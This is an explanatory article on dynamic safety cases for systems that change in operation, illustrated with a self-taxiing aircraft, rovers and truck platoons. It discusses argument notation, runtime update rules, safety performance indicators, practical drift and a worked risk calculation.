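# Dynamic safety cases for systems that change in operation, and whether automating them weakens human safety judgement

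## What is a safety case, and why does change in operation threaten it?

A safety case is a reasoned explanation, with evidence, of why a system that could hurt people is safe enough to use. Companies and public bodies write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms, aircraft, cars and medical devices. The usual definition, from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry, is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for one application in one operating environment. The limit to one application and environment matters because nobody can show that an aircraft is safe in general, only that it is safe enough for a stated job in stated conditions.

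A claim is a statement in the safety case that its writers argue is true. Evidence is the material that supports it, such as test results, calculations, simulations and service records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In *Safety Case Development*, Wilson, Kelly and McDermid give an example in which the argument is that two parallel channels are enough to make a system safe, as long as they fail independently. The evidence is a reliability calculation for the hardware and an analysis showing that no single fault disables both channels. Without the argument, a reader would not know why the second analysis was included. The Military Aviation Authority's *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation*, a 2019 notice from the UK regulator of military flying, calls evidence without argument meaningless, whatever its quality or quantity.

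### An aircraft that taxis itself

Boeing built TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the ground without a pilot's input. Safety researchers have used it, or close variants, as a test case for years. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) studies the same problem for a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres per second, and *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) still uses TaxiNet.

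A camera on the aircraft's wing points forward along the runway. A neural network uses each image to estimate how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centre line, and the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway's. A conventional controller uses those estimates to steer. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes a version whose network has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. Engineers train the network beforehand on example images, and it does not keep learning as the aircraft moves.

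Two requirements are easy to confuse here. The aircraft should stay close to the centre line, and it should not run off the side of the runway. For the first, Asaadi and colleagues use a limit of 2 metres, while *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) uses 1.5 metres, a requirement given by Boeing. An aircraft 3 metres off the line has failed the first requirement, but if the runway is of ordinary width, the aircraft is still on it and has caused no harm.

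Denney and Pai (2024) give the fullest account of the risk in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*. They consider an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, in low visibility and without crosswind. The hazard, meaning a system state that can lead to harm, is that the aircraft exceeds its allowed distance from the centre line. The harm is an overrun at the side of the runway. They show two of the many possible causes: a controller fault that steers the aircraft away from the line, and centre-line markings that the camera cannot see.

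Five barriers, which are safety measures that stop a chain of events from causing harm or limit the harm, protect against these. Runtime monitoring, controller failover, redundancy and perception failover (which disengages the neural network) act before the aircraft breaches its limit, and emergency braking acts afterwards.

Denney and Pai rate the overrun on a standard aviation grid that uses letters for probability, from A (frequent) to E (extremely improbable), and numbers for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 5 (minimal). Without the barriers, the overrun scores 4A, a medium risk. With them, it scores 4D, a low risk, because the barriers make an overrun less likely but don't change its severity. This 4D rating is the residual risk, which is what remains after all the safety measures. Their example also includes a target of no more than one overrun at the side per million taxi operations,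 across all the relevant operating conditions.

### The argument as a diagram

Engineers often draw safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines its symbols. Rectangles hold claims, called "goals"; parallelograms hold "strategies", the reasoning that breaks a goal into smaller goals; and circles hold "solutions", which are references to evidence. Context and assumptions sit to the side. A solid-headed arrow runs from a goal to whatever supports it, and a hollow-headed one runs to the context in which the goal holds.

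A small argument for the taxiing aircraft can follow the pattern that Denney and Pai recommend. It works backwards from the harm to its causes, and each step includes the claims that the barriers work and that the causes are as rare as estimated.

| Element | Kind | Content | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | The aircraft will not leave the side of the runway while taxiing | (top claim) |
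| C1 | Context | Aircraft, camera, network and controller in the approved version | G1 |
| C2 | Context | 25 knots, dusk, low visibility, wet runway, no crosswind | G1 |
| C3 | Context | "Will not" means no more often than the approved target allows | G1 |
| S1 | Strategy | Argue over each listed cause of a breach of the offset limit, then over recovery from a breach | G1 |
| C4 | Context | The hazard log, a register of known hazards and their causes | S1 |
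| A1 | Assumption | The hazard log is complete | S1 |
| G2 | Goal | Controller faults are rare, and controller failover copes with them | S1 |
| G3 | Goal | Markings are hard to see in no more than the estimated share of taxi operations | S1 |
| G4 | Goal | When markings are hard to see, perception failover disengages the network in time | S1 |
| G5 | Goal | After a breach, emergency braking stops the aircraft on the runway | S1 |
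| Sn1 | Solution | Controller fault analysis and failover tests | G2 |
| Sn2 | Solution | Records of runway surface and weather | G3 |
| Sn3 | Solution | Flight tests of perception failover | G4 |
| Sn4 | Solution | Braking tests | G5 |

Anyone who makes this argument asserts that if G2 to G5 are all true in the stated context, then G1 is also true. That step can be disputed, like everything else in the diagram. Most safety arguments are inductive, so good premises make the conclusion probable but don't prove it. The Working Group's standard warns that drawing an argument neatly doesn't make it true, and critics have long complained that some safety cases amount to paperwork.

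An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge that stops people from having full confidence in a claim. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, list ways software tests can leave such a gap. For instance, the test cases may miss part of the requirement, or the testers may have examined a different version of the system without noticing. For the taxiing aircraft, an obvious deficit is that nobody has shown whether perception failover works on a runway whose markings look unlike any in the flight tests.

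A defeater is a reason why a claim, or the step that supports it, might be wrong. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, distinguishes challenges that rebut a claim from challenges that undercut it. A flight record in which the network stayed engaged for a long stretch of hidden centre line would rebut G4, because it would be evidence for the opposite conclusion. Discovering that every flight test behind Sn3 took place on a dry runway would undercut the link between Sn3 and G4. G4 might still be true, but the tests would no longer show it for the wet runway in C2. In the notation, a dashed arrow marks a challenge, and a cross marks whatever it defeats. Good evidence against a challenge can defeat it too.

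### What can change after approval

The argument for G1 depends on six things, and each of them can move once the aircraft is in service.

- The design (C1). A later batch of aircraft carries its camera at a slightly different angle.
- The configuration, meaning the versions and settings actually installed (also C1). A mechanic replaces a camera and keeps the old calibration.
- The environment (C2). The airline adds a route that needs taxiing at dawn, or the airport repaints its runway.
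- The list of hazards (C4 and A1). Crews report a cause of drifting off the line that nobody had written down.
- The risk estimates (G3). Paint wears, and the markings are hard to see more often than the old records suggested.
- The claims about safeguards (G2, G4 and G5). Brakes age, or someone adjusts the point at which the network disengages.

Four sources of change can threaten a safety case: the system itself, its environment, the way people operate it, and what people know about its risks. We distinguish them because people learn about them in different ways. For example, a software release has a date and an author, but nobody issues a notice when paint fades.

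Changes to the system include repairs, software updates and, for a neural network, retraining. Retraining can fix some faults and still make a network worse in other conditions. Fremont and colleagues tested Boeing's original network in more than 4,000 simulated runs, many of which began well off the centre line. In 55% of the runs the aircraft got within 1.5 metres of the line inside ten seconds and stayed there; in 9% it left the runway. After retraining on more varied images, those figures were 82% and 3.9%. The team then trained a version with extra weight on the start of the runway and on an awkward intersection with another runway. Overall success rose to 86%, but on the rest of the runway this version did worse than the earlier retrained ones. A further attempt, which added intersection images to the existing training set, lowered success to 73%. TaxiNet was a prototype that nobody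 meant to deploy, so we can infer little from these rates about a finished product. But retraining a finished product can also make it worse in some conditions, so flight tests of one version are weak evidence about the next.

These were all separate releases, and the network stays fixed between them, so testers can examine it before it flies and C1 can refer to a specific version. A system that learns in the field is harder to argue about because its behaviour changes in service. Its test evidence describes the network as it was before those changes, and two aircraft that were identical on delivery may differ after a winter at different airports. Asaadi and colleagues warn that such learning can invalidate an accepted safety case. They would still revise the structured argument only between missions, at well-defined points, because, they argue, its main purpose is to convince people. Numerical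 measures of confidence, which machines can act on, could update during the mission.

A change in the environment can invalidate a safety argument even if the aircraft stays exactly as approved. As *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out, engineers train the network on a finite set of images, whereas real images vary with light, weather and flaws in the camera. The effect depends on the network. Asaadi and colleagues took a network trained on clear-weather images and tested it in simulation under an overcast sky at 12:15 p.m. Its estimates revealed about 1% of the cases in which the aircraft was more than 2 metres off the line. Another network, trained on clear and overcast afternoons, detected between 85% and 95% of such cases in morning conditions that were not in its training data.

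People also change how they use a system, usually for sensible reasons. In Denney and Pai's example, an airport wants aircraft off the runway sooner. On a large, dry runway in clear weather, operators let the aircraft wander further from the line or delay when the network disengages. Nothing bad happens, so the new habit looks safe, and the safety margin can shrink unnoticed, which safety engineers call practical drift. By then the aircraft is in states that claims such as G4 ruled out.

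What people know about a system can change even when the aircraft, the airport and the crew do not. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the original network tracked the line erratically on bright, cloudless afternoons, although it did very well at noon. They suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behaviour disappeared. The network had this weakness before anyone discovered it. A slide in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) suggests that an argument which needs updating after operation was invalid to begin with. That seems right for a discovery like the shadow, but too harsh where an argument was sound for the approved network and somebody later replaced the network.

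An organisation also loses knowledge of its risks when a key person leaves. Wilson and colleagues observe that a safety case often depends on a few such people, because the document omits the assumptions behind design decisions.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

No set of barriers removes all risk, so someone has to decide whether to accept what remains. In British defence, this falls to named individuals called "Duty Holders". According to the Military Aviation Authority, policy requires them to manage the risk wherever an activity poses a credible and foreseeable risk to life. They must keep the risk tolerable and also "as low as reasonably practicable", which roughly means that any further reduction would cost far more than the added safety is worth. These are separate tests. A one-in-a-million chance of an overrun might be tolerable but still fail the second test if a cheap change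 to the camera would halve it.

In civil aviation, regulations and approval processes generally set the acceptable level of risk, often as a numerical target. Denney and Pai note that more than one level of risk could plausibly meet the target for the taxiing aircraft. Either the medium risk without barriers or the low risk with them could therefore be the approved baseline, and they assume it is the low risk.

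Someone accepting the residual risk for G1 therefore has to weigh how bad an overrun would be and for whom, how far a few dozen flight tests support a claim about a million taxi operations, which assurance deficits are tolerable, and whether taxiing more slowly would be worth the delay to the aircraft behind. These judgements apply to the system that C1 and C2 describe. If the network, the runway or the crew's habits have since changed, the duty holder is carrying a risk that nobody has assessed.

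Denney and colleagues outline the options when the estimated probability of harm rises. If it is now above the target, their general advice is to stop operation, reassess the risk and add barriers or redesign. If it is still below the target, the operator can strengthen the barriers until the old level returns or accept the higher risk, but the calculation does not determine which to do.

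## How does a dynamic safety case work?

A dynamic safety case is a safety case that engineers connect to data from the running system and revise during the system's life, partly by rules planned in advance and partly by hand. Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York proposed the idea in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), a short paper in the "new ideas" track of a software engineering conference.

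Habli explains the proposal in more detail in *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, a talk based on the paper. Mälardalen University announced a talk of that title for June 2015 (*IDT Open Seminar*, 2015), but the surviving slides cite a 2018 paper, so they come from a later version.

The proposal has four aims. Continuity means that safety assessment continues after approval, because safety depends on how the system operates. Proactivity means watching for the precursors of dangerous behaviour as well as for faults and failures. One precursor would be an aircraft wandering a little further from the centre line each week, even if nothing has broken. Computability means calculating the current level of confidence from operating data. Habli suggests that this needs a high degree of automation and formality, but he puts a question mark after the suggestion. Updatability means that an argument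 may have unfinished parts, as long as it is well formed and shows those parts as open tasks. This last aim differs most from ordinary practice, in which a safety case should be complete when somebody signs it.

### From a gap in knowledge to a rule

Maintaining a dynamic safety case involves a cycle of four activities: identify, monitor, analyse and respond. In the taxiing aircraft example, one assurance deficit was that nobody had shown whether perception failover works on a runway whose markings look unlike any in the flight tests.

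In the identify step, engineers list such deficits and map each to "assurance variables", which are measurable properties of the system or its environment. Here the variable might be how much of the centre line is visible in each camera image. In the monitor step, they collect data on that variable. Habli defines a monitor as a period together with a function that maps assurance variables to a category or a number. For example, it could return "clear", "worn" or "hidden" every ten seconds, or the average percentage of the line visible over a day.

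Software analyses the result by checking it against a threshold and updating confidence in the claims that depend on it. Those claims may support others, so the software has to update confidence in the higher claims too. Habli mentions Bayesian reasoning as one way to do this. The response can be a change to the system, its environment or the safety case, and it follows update rules. Engineers base these rules on how much the new data affect confidence, which responses they have already planned, how much they have automated, and how urgent the matter is.

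Much of this was a plan for research. Habli asks how engineers should choose the most important deficits, and whether automatically restructuring an argument needs a new theory. Nine years after the proposal, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) still criticised the foundational work for not explaining how to define the monitors, link a violation to the safety case, or respond to the violation. Denney and Pai answered part of this in the same year by attaching the measurements to their model of events and barriers.

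### Two update rules

Habli gives two example rules. The first concerns an assumption about traffic. Suppose that part of an argument holds only if traffic density stays below some number n. In slightly simplified notation, the rule is:

`not (trafficDensity < n) ⇒ replace each dependent element with nothing`

When the monitor reports a density of n or more, the software deletes the branch that relied on the assumption. People have already set the value of n and decided which elements depend on it, and nobody has to approve the deletion itself. But somebody still has to decide whether the system may keep operating without that branch, and what could replace it. Habli gives no rule for restoring the branch when traffic density falls below n.

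Deletion can also hide a gap in the argument. If a claim rested on three sub-claims and the software removes one, the diagram shows a claim with two well-supported sub-claims. The claim then looks better supported than it did when the failed assumption was visible. A tool that applies this rule should therefore leave a mark where the branch was.

The second rule deals with confidence:

`confidence(NodeX) < n ⇒ for each item of evidence E behind NodeX, createTask(engineer, inspect(E), urgent)`

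If confidence in claim X falls below n, an engineer receives an urgent task for every piece of evidence that X depends on. The rule does not change the argument itself. The engineer must judge whether the evidence still holds, whether the claim is still justified without it, and what to do if it isn't. This rule leaves far more to a person than the first one does, and it depends on that person having time. A claim with forty items of evidence would produce forty urgent tasks, and the rule does not specify whether the system should keep running while the engineer works through them.

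### AdvoCATE

NASA Ames has developed these ideas furthest in AdvoCATE, the Assurance Case Automation Toolset. Engineers use it to keep the hazard log, the barrier diagrams and the structured argument in one linked model.

Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, in *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, connected AdvoCATE to Troupe, a NASA project to build a fleet of rovers that map their surroundings together. Each rover has a noisy position sensor and uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for smoothing noisy measurements, to estimate its position more accurately. A few wildly wrong readings can distort this estimate, so the team added two safeguards to remove such readings first, and estimated that the safeguards would catch 99% of them.

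That 99% was an estimate made before operation, and the residual risk of a rover misjudging its position depends on it. The team wrote the related requirements in a restricted form of English that software can translate into logic. One calls for a warning flag if the position signal's quality stays critical for more than a second. Other tools then generated monitoring programs from the requirements, and the ground control software tracks figures such as the number of position errors detected. People on the ground can only partly check the estimate against these figures, because the monitors count the bad readings they catch, and checking the 99% also requires the number they missed.

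Denney and colleagues, in their 2023 slides on AdvoCATE, separate updates during a mission from updates between missions. During a mission, the software reacts to events. When the taxiing aircraft reaches a runway intersection with no centre line, the software flags the camera image as unusual, forecasts the probability that the aircraft will exceed the offset limit, and triggers a contingency action. Between missions, people can change the barriers, the requirements and the argument. The slides list the process for deciding on those changes among the next steps.

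AdvoCATE also lets engineers attach a condition to a piece of evidence, so that the evidence counts only while the condition holds. One example requires a monitored signal to have arrived at each of the last three time steps. Another compares an anomaly score for a neural network's input with a threshold of 20. Engineers could attach a similar condition to flight tests of perception failover, so that the tests stop supporting the claim when a runway looks too different from the tested ones.

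The tool colours each item of conditional evidence according to the monitored data. Green stands for very high or full confidence, red for very low or none, and orange for uncertainty. Colours then pass up the argument by simple rules:

- A parent claim is green only if all its sub-claims are green.
- It is orange if some sub-claims are orange or green and none of the others is red.
- Under the strict version, it is red if any sub-claim is red.
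- Under the permissive version, it is red if some sub-claims are red and none of the others is green.

Suppose a claim has two sub-claims, one red and one green. The red sub-claim prevents the parent claim from being green or orange. The strict rule makes the parent red. The permissive rule would do so only if the other sub-claim were also not green, so under that rule the parent appears to have no colour.

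| Sub-claims | Strict rules | Permissive rules |
|---|---|---|
| Green, green | Green | Green |
| Green, orange | Orange | Orange |
| Orange, orange | Orange | Orange |
| Red, orange | Red | Red |
| Red, red | Red | Red |
| Red, green | Red | No colour assigned |

The same gap appears with any number of sub-claims if at least one is red and at least one is green. AdvoCATE may have a default for this case, but the slides don't include one.

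The gap matters because it appears when one safeguard has failed and the others look fine, which is the case people most need to see. Denney and colleagues present both versions for arguments in which the parent needs all its sub-claims. The strict version is right for these arguments, because the probability that several claims are all true can never exceed the probability of the least likely one. High confidence in the brakes therefore can't make up for low confidence in perception failover. The drawback is that a camera that briefly loses the line may turn everything above it red. A red parent means only that the argument no longer supports the claim, and the aircraft may still be safe.

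Three colours carry little information, and the slides mention finer alternatives, including subjective logic, a way of calculating with uncertain beliefs. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, give each claim a degree of belief b, of disbelief d and of uncertainty u, which add up to 1. With r favourable observations, s unfavourable ones and a constant W, usually 2, the formulas are:

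b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W)

Their example is a neural network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, so b is about 0.956, d about 0.043 and u about 0.001. They then add some uncertainty by hand, because the test images may not be good enough. In simulated driving, a monitor counts the camera frames in which the network misses more than a set share of nearby cones. Belief in the claim rises gradually while there are no violations and drops at once when one occurs.

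Herd and colleagues chose this behaviour over an ordinary Bayesian update, in which a single violation after thousands of good frames would barely change the result. The quick reaction is useful as an alarm. But the resulting number is no longer an estimate of how often the network fails, so it isn't comparable with a target such as one overrun per million taxi operations.

### Systems that reconfigure themselves

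A system that changes its own configuration during operation, perhaps many times a day, poses a different problem, because no engineer can rewrite the argument each time. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents a method called ENTRUST, which leaves blanks in the argument for the software to fill.

One example is an underwater vehicle with three sensors. It must take at least 20 accurate measurements for every 10 metres travelled, and its sensors may use no more than 120 joules over that distance. Among the configurations that meet both requirements, it should choose the one that uses the least energy and time combined. As a failsafe, the vehicle must stop if the controller finds no suitable configuration within two seconds of a change in a sensor's rate.

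Before deployment, engineers use a model checker, a program that examines every state a model can reach, to show that the controller always respects the failsafe. This completes that part of the argument. The evidence for the other requirements depends on how the sensors behave at sea, so the argument contains placeholders for it.

In a simulated mission, the third sensor slowed from four measurements a second to one. The controller checked 147 combinations of speed and active sensors, switched to the first two sensors at 3.2 metres per second, and put the results into the safety argument's placeholders. With its old settings, the vehicle would have taken only 13 measurements per 10 metres. Checks like this took less than 1.5 seconds, but the time grows exponentially with the size of the system. Calinescu and colleagues consider their version suitable for up to hundreds of configurations.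 The software keeps every version of the argument for auditors to review, and human operators of supervised systems can use these versions to endorse major changes.

Mirzaei, Cârlan and colleagues object in *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases* (2022) that rechecking every requirement after each change takes too long for systems that must adapt quickly. They divide the safety case into modules that correspond to the system's services. For instance, a robot's obstacle-mapping service may combine a distance sensor, an obstacle detector and a map generator. Engineers argue the safety of each basic service in advance. When the robot combines its services in a new way, software assembles the matching modules into a new safety case.

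This saves work only if the basic modules stay true. Mirzaei and colleagues assume that they do, because reconfiguration changes how services are connected, not the services themselves. That is reasonable for reconfiguration, but a distance sensor can also become less reliable with age, which would make its module false in every combination that includes it.

A third approach gives the machines only the conclusions of the safety argument. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021; first published in 2015) describes Conditional Safety Certificates, or ConSerts. Each certificate lists the guarantees a machine can give and the conditions for each. Some conditions are demands on other machines, and others are facts to check during operation. Safety experts or an authorised body issue the certificate after a strict manual check of the underlying argument. In operation, the machines only work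 out which conditions are true. For example, a baler that steers the tractor pulling it could offer full automation in remote fields and require a higher standard of reliability near houses.

*Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) applies ConSerts to two trucks driving close together to save fuel. A person drives the first truck, and software controls the speed of the second. The second truck may follow at a short distance if the communication delay is under 300 milliseconds, it can determine its own speed reliably, and the first truck guarantees its reported speed to within 2 km/h. The first truck can guarantee this while two separate speed measurements work, one from the wheels and one from the engine. If the wheel measurement fails, the first truck can guarantee its speed only to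 within 4 km/h, and the second truck falls back to a weaker guarantee with a longer gap. If the conditions for that guarantee also fail, the trucks stop cooperating in this way.

Experts have already checked all three outcomes in this example, so nobody revises the argument. Checking in advance makes ConSerts easier to approve than an argument that software rewrites, but less flexible. The conditions are either true or false, and Reich and colleagues leave reasoning with probabilities to future work.

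The approaches also differ in how much power the evaluation has over the machine. In the truck example, it determines how closely the trucks may drive. *ACCESS* (2024), a general method for building safety cases alongside the system's design, is more cautious. Engineers choose which parts of the safety case become dynamic, and software continuously checks those parts but may only report whether they are still valid. The system can use that report to return to a safe state. Because the safety case software must not take control itself, a bug in it can't steer the machine directly.

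### Keeping the argument in step with the design

The approaches above react to events in operation, but an argument can also go out of date when engineers change the design or its requirements and forget to update the argument. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) address this with formal verification, which means proving properties of a mathematical model of the system.

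One example is a robot that patrols a nuclear storage site. It slows down when radiation passes one threshold and halts when it passes a second. Engineers write properties to check, such as the probability that the robot enters a forbidden zone. Each time they save the file of properties, a program called PRISM2GSN reruns the checks and generates a new argument in Goal Structuring Notation, with one goal for each property and the result of the check as evidence. Generating the argument automatically removes copying errors, but the argument is only as good as the list of properties, because each goal comes straight from that list.

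The wider plan also covers operation. Engineers would set a minimum confidence for a goal, such as 0.95, and the software would reopen the goal if confidence fell below it. After a change, the software would sort the affected goals into valid, invalid and uncertain, and engineers would renew the evidence in an order based on cost and danger. Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that works before deployment, and they still insert the labels for the later stages by hand.

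Dynamic safety cases have had little use in service. Calinescu and colleagues tested ENTRUST on the simulated vehicle and on a prototype currency trading system. Buysse and colleagues, who study robots that work next to people, wrote in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (2025) that practical applications remain scarce. The examples show that the mechanisms can work, but they are weak evidence that a company could run a dynamic safety case for ten years.

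### Was the argument wrong from the start?

Denney and colleagues report a traditional view that a safety argument that needs updating was invalid to begin with. If so, all these methods come too late. The objection is reasonable, because whoever approved the system relied on the argument's premises. If operation shows that a premise is false, correcting the document does not help the people who were exposed to the risk in the meantime. A company might also start operating with thin evidence and promise to collect the rest as customers use the system.

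The objection is too harsh where the system has changed since approval, as with a replaced network. Engineers can also answer it by asking people to approve the change in advance. The underwater vehicle starts at zero speed with all its sensors off, which satisfies the failsafe before the software fills any placeholders. The second truck's longer gap was in its certificate from the beginning. In both cases the approved argument already covers the change, and the software only selects the part that applies.

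This reply works for foreseen changes, but not if the rovers' safeguards catch 90% of bad readings when the argument assumed 99%. In that case the objection is correct that the old argument was wrong about the risk. But such an error should be found quickly, and it would last longer in a safety case that nobody compares with operating data.

### What a rule can't update

Rules can change a value, such as the estimated share of taxi operations with hidden markings. They can also change a claim's status from green to red, connect a claim to new evidence, delete a branch of the argument, or assemble a new argument from approved parts. All of these changes use elements that people have already described.

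Monitoring cannot flag a hazard that nobody has listed. Engineers choose what to monitor because of a gap they have noticed, so an unlisted hazard has no variable, threshold or branch that could turn red. For the taxiing aircraft, every monitored claim could be green while the assumption that the hazard log is complete is false. ENTRUST and ConSerts have the same limit. Calinescu and colleagues leave the claim that engineers have identified the relevant failures to other processes. In the truck example, Reich and colleagues require that all relevant failure modes have been identified, and support this with an analysis from before deployment.

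Anomaly detectors help a little, because they can flag an image as unlike the training images even if nobody anticipated the difference. A rule could then turn the flag into a task for an engineer, who would still have to work out what the camera had seen, whether it could lead to harm, and which barrier would help. These detectors also miss hazards that don't show up in the images, such as a new habit among the crew.

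Habli is fairly optimistic about unknown hazards. He notes that almost all theories of safety suggest accidents are rarely total surprises. Information about the hazard usually exists somewhere, but it is hard to find or complicated to analyse, or people give it low priority. In the same talk, he shows pages from a Boeing 757's quick-reference handbook, first as printed and then with pilots' annotations. One of these annotations may be the first record of a hazard, and none of the monitors described above would detect it.

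## How can operating data show that risk has risen?

A system can become much more dangerous long before it causes an accident. To notice the increased risk in time, operators have to watch for smaller events, such as a safeguard failing when an aircraft needed it, and connect them to claims in the safety case.

Denney and Pai begin with measures, which are directly observable quantities such as the aircraft's distance from the centre line. A metric is a value calculated from measures or other metrics, such as the number of taxi operations in which perception failover didn't disengage the neural network when it should have. An indicator adds a threshold and an exposure, which is the period or number of operations over which to count. An indicator that bears on safety, such as "No more than 2 failed disengagements in 10 taxi operations", is a safety performance indicator.

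### Tying an indicator to a claim

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires safety performance indicators. It defines one as a metric, supported by evidence, that is compared with a threshold on which a claim in the safety case depends. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), a blog post about the standard, explains that a looser definition tempted people to include metrics unrelated to safety. Its example is smooth cornering, which passengers like but is an ordinary performance measure.

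Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators count earlier signs of trouble, such as pedestrians that one sensor failed to detect. For the taxiing aircraft, overruns are a lagging indicator and failed disengagements are a leading one. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, lagging indicators alone do not satisfy UL 4600. The standard also strongly recommends checking the leading indicators' predictions against later outcomes and recalibrating the indicators.

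The same paper spells out an argument that UL 4600 leaves implicit. The argument's top claim is that the indicators keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. For that to be true, the indicators must cover enough of the safety case, and the company must analyse breaches in time and respond adequately. For example, it might slow the vehicles down, keep them out of certain areas or, in an extreme case, ground the fleet.

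On this account, a breach means that the claim is false, but the claim may also be false when no breach has occurred. Ten taxi operations on a freshly painted runway would produce no failed disengagements, whether or not the failover worked. The paper therefore proposes "meta-SPIs", which monitor the indicators. One flags any loss that happened without a breach lower in the argument. Another flags a repeat breach that occurs before engineers have finished analysing the previous one, a sign that they can't keep up.

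### Practical drift

The term practical drift comes from Scott Snook's analysis of the accidental shootdown of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, which killed 26 peacekeepers. ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules* quotes his definition of it as the "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures".

A safety management manual on Uniting Aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization's news site, shows a system's intended performance as a straight baseline from the first day of operation. The baseline is based on the assumptions that the technology is available, that staff are trained and motivated, and that the rules determine how people behave. Practical drift is the growing gap between this baseline and what people actually do. An accident may close the gap only for a while. The aviation safety consultant Bob Baron describes an airline whose staff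 ignored shift handover procedures until an accident happened. The airline immediately tried to return to its baseline, but Baron warns that organisations drift away again over time.

Environmental change can look similar to practical drift in the accident record. Denney and Pai distinguish them by whether the change happens inside or outside the system. Delaying the point at which the network disengages is therefore practical drift, while fading runway paint is environmental change. In their risk model, practical drift lowers the probability that a barrier works, while faded paint raises the probability of the event that the barrier has to handle. An airport that confuses the two may repaint its runway when it should have restored the earlier disengagement point.

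Operators who relax a barrier must also keep the old definition of failure, or the number of recorded failures would fall as the safety margin shrank. Denney and Pai still count a disengagement as failed if the network now disengages later than the safety case specified.

### The taxiing aircraft in numbers

Suppose engineers run 32 flight tests of perception failover and it works in 24. Denney and Pai represent these results as Beta(24, 8), a probability distribution for the unknown chance that failover works. The two numbers are the successes and failures so far, and the mean is 24/32, or 0.75. Each new success adds one to the first number, and each new failure adds one to the second.

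The indicator comes from the same tests. One standard deviation above the mean is about 0.83, which the paper converts to at least eight successes (at most two failures) in ten operations.

The airport then delays disengagement to get aircraft off the runway sooner. Over the next ten operations in the same conditions, failover fails four times. This breaches the indicator, and the distribution becomes Beta(30, 12), with a mean of 0.714.

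The estimate of how often markings are hidden also rises. Earlier records gave Beta(10, 190), a mean of 5% of taxi operations. Failover can fail on demand only when it is needed, so Denney and Pai infer that the markings were hidden in four of the ten operations. Updating the estimate with these operations gives Beta(14, 196), a mean of 6.7%.

With both changes, the estimated chance of an overrun rises from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000, which gives a risk ratio (new estimate divided by old) of 1.49. The risk category is still 4D, or low, because each category covers a wide range of probabilities. Denney and Pai note that the unchanged category suggests the new practice may be acceptably safe, but that the ratio shows risk increasing. The ratio is a better warning than the category. Denney and Pai also suggest fitting a line to successive ratios, so that a steady upward slope reveals drift.

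The airport then lets aircraft stray further from the centre line, so emergency braking starts later. The chance that braking works, estimated from operating data, is about 0.96. The estimated chance of an overrun is now about 24 in 100,000, above the target.

| | Before service | After failover is relaxed | After braking is relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that failover works | 0.75 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
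| Taxi operations with hidden markings | 5% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Estimated overruns per 100,000 operations | 1.60 | 2.39 | about 24 |
| Risk ratio | 1 | 1.49 | about 15 |

There may not have been an accident by this point. Even if the risk of an overrun is 24 in 100,000 per operation, an airport has a 79% chance of completing 1,000 such operations without one.

### What counts as a test of the safeguard?

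Denney and Pai count the demands on failover inconsistently. When they update the failover estimate, they treat all ten operations as demands, so the six without a failure count as successes. When they update the estimate for hidden markings, they infer that the aircraft needed failover only four times. If there were four demands, failover failed every time. The other six operations then provide no evidence about whether it works, and the distribution should be Beta(24, 12), with a mean of 0.667.

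The markings were hidden at least four times, and they may also have been hidden on operations where failover worked. If all ten operations were demands on failover, the failover estimate of 0.714 is right, but the markings were hidden ten times. The published calculation uses the more favourable count for each estimate.

| | As published | Four demands | Ten demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that failover works | 0.714 | 0.667 | 0.714 |
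| Taxi operations with hidden markings | 6.7% | 6.7% | 9.5% |
| Risk ratio | 1.49 | about 1.7 | about 2.1 |

Denney and Pai don't give the last two ratios, which follow approximately from the published figures if the rest of the risk model stays the same. Any number of demands between four and ten gives a ratio between these two, so every consistent count gives a larger rise in risk than the one in the paper.

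The number of demands also affects how surprising four failures should be. If failover still worked 75% of the time, four or more failures in ten demands would happen by chance about 22% of the time, but four failures in four demands only about 0.4% of the time. An engineer could reasonably wait for more data in the first case, but should probably restore the old setting that day in the second.

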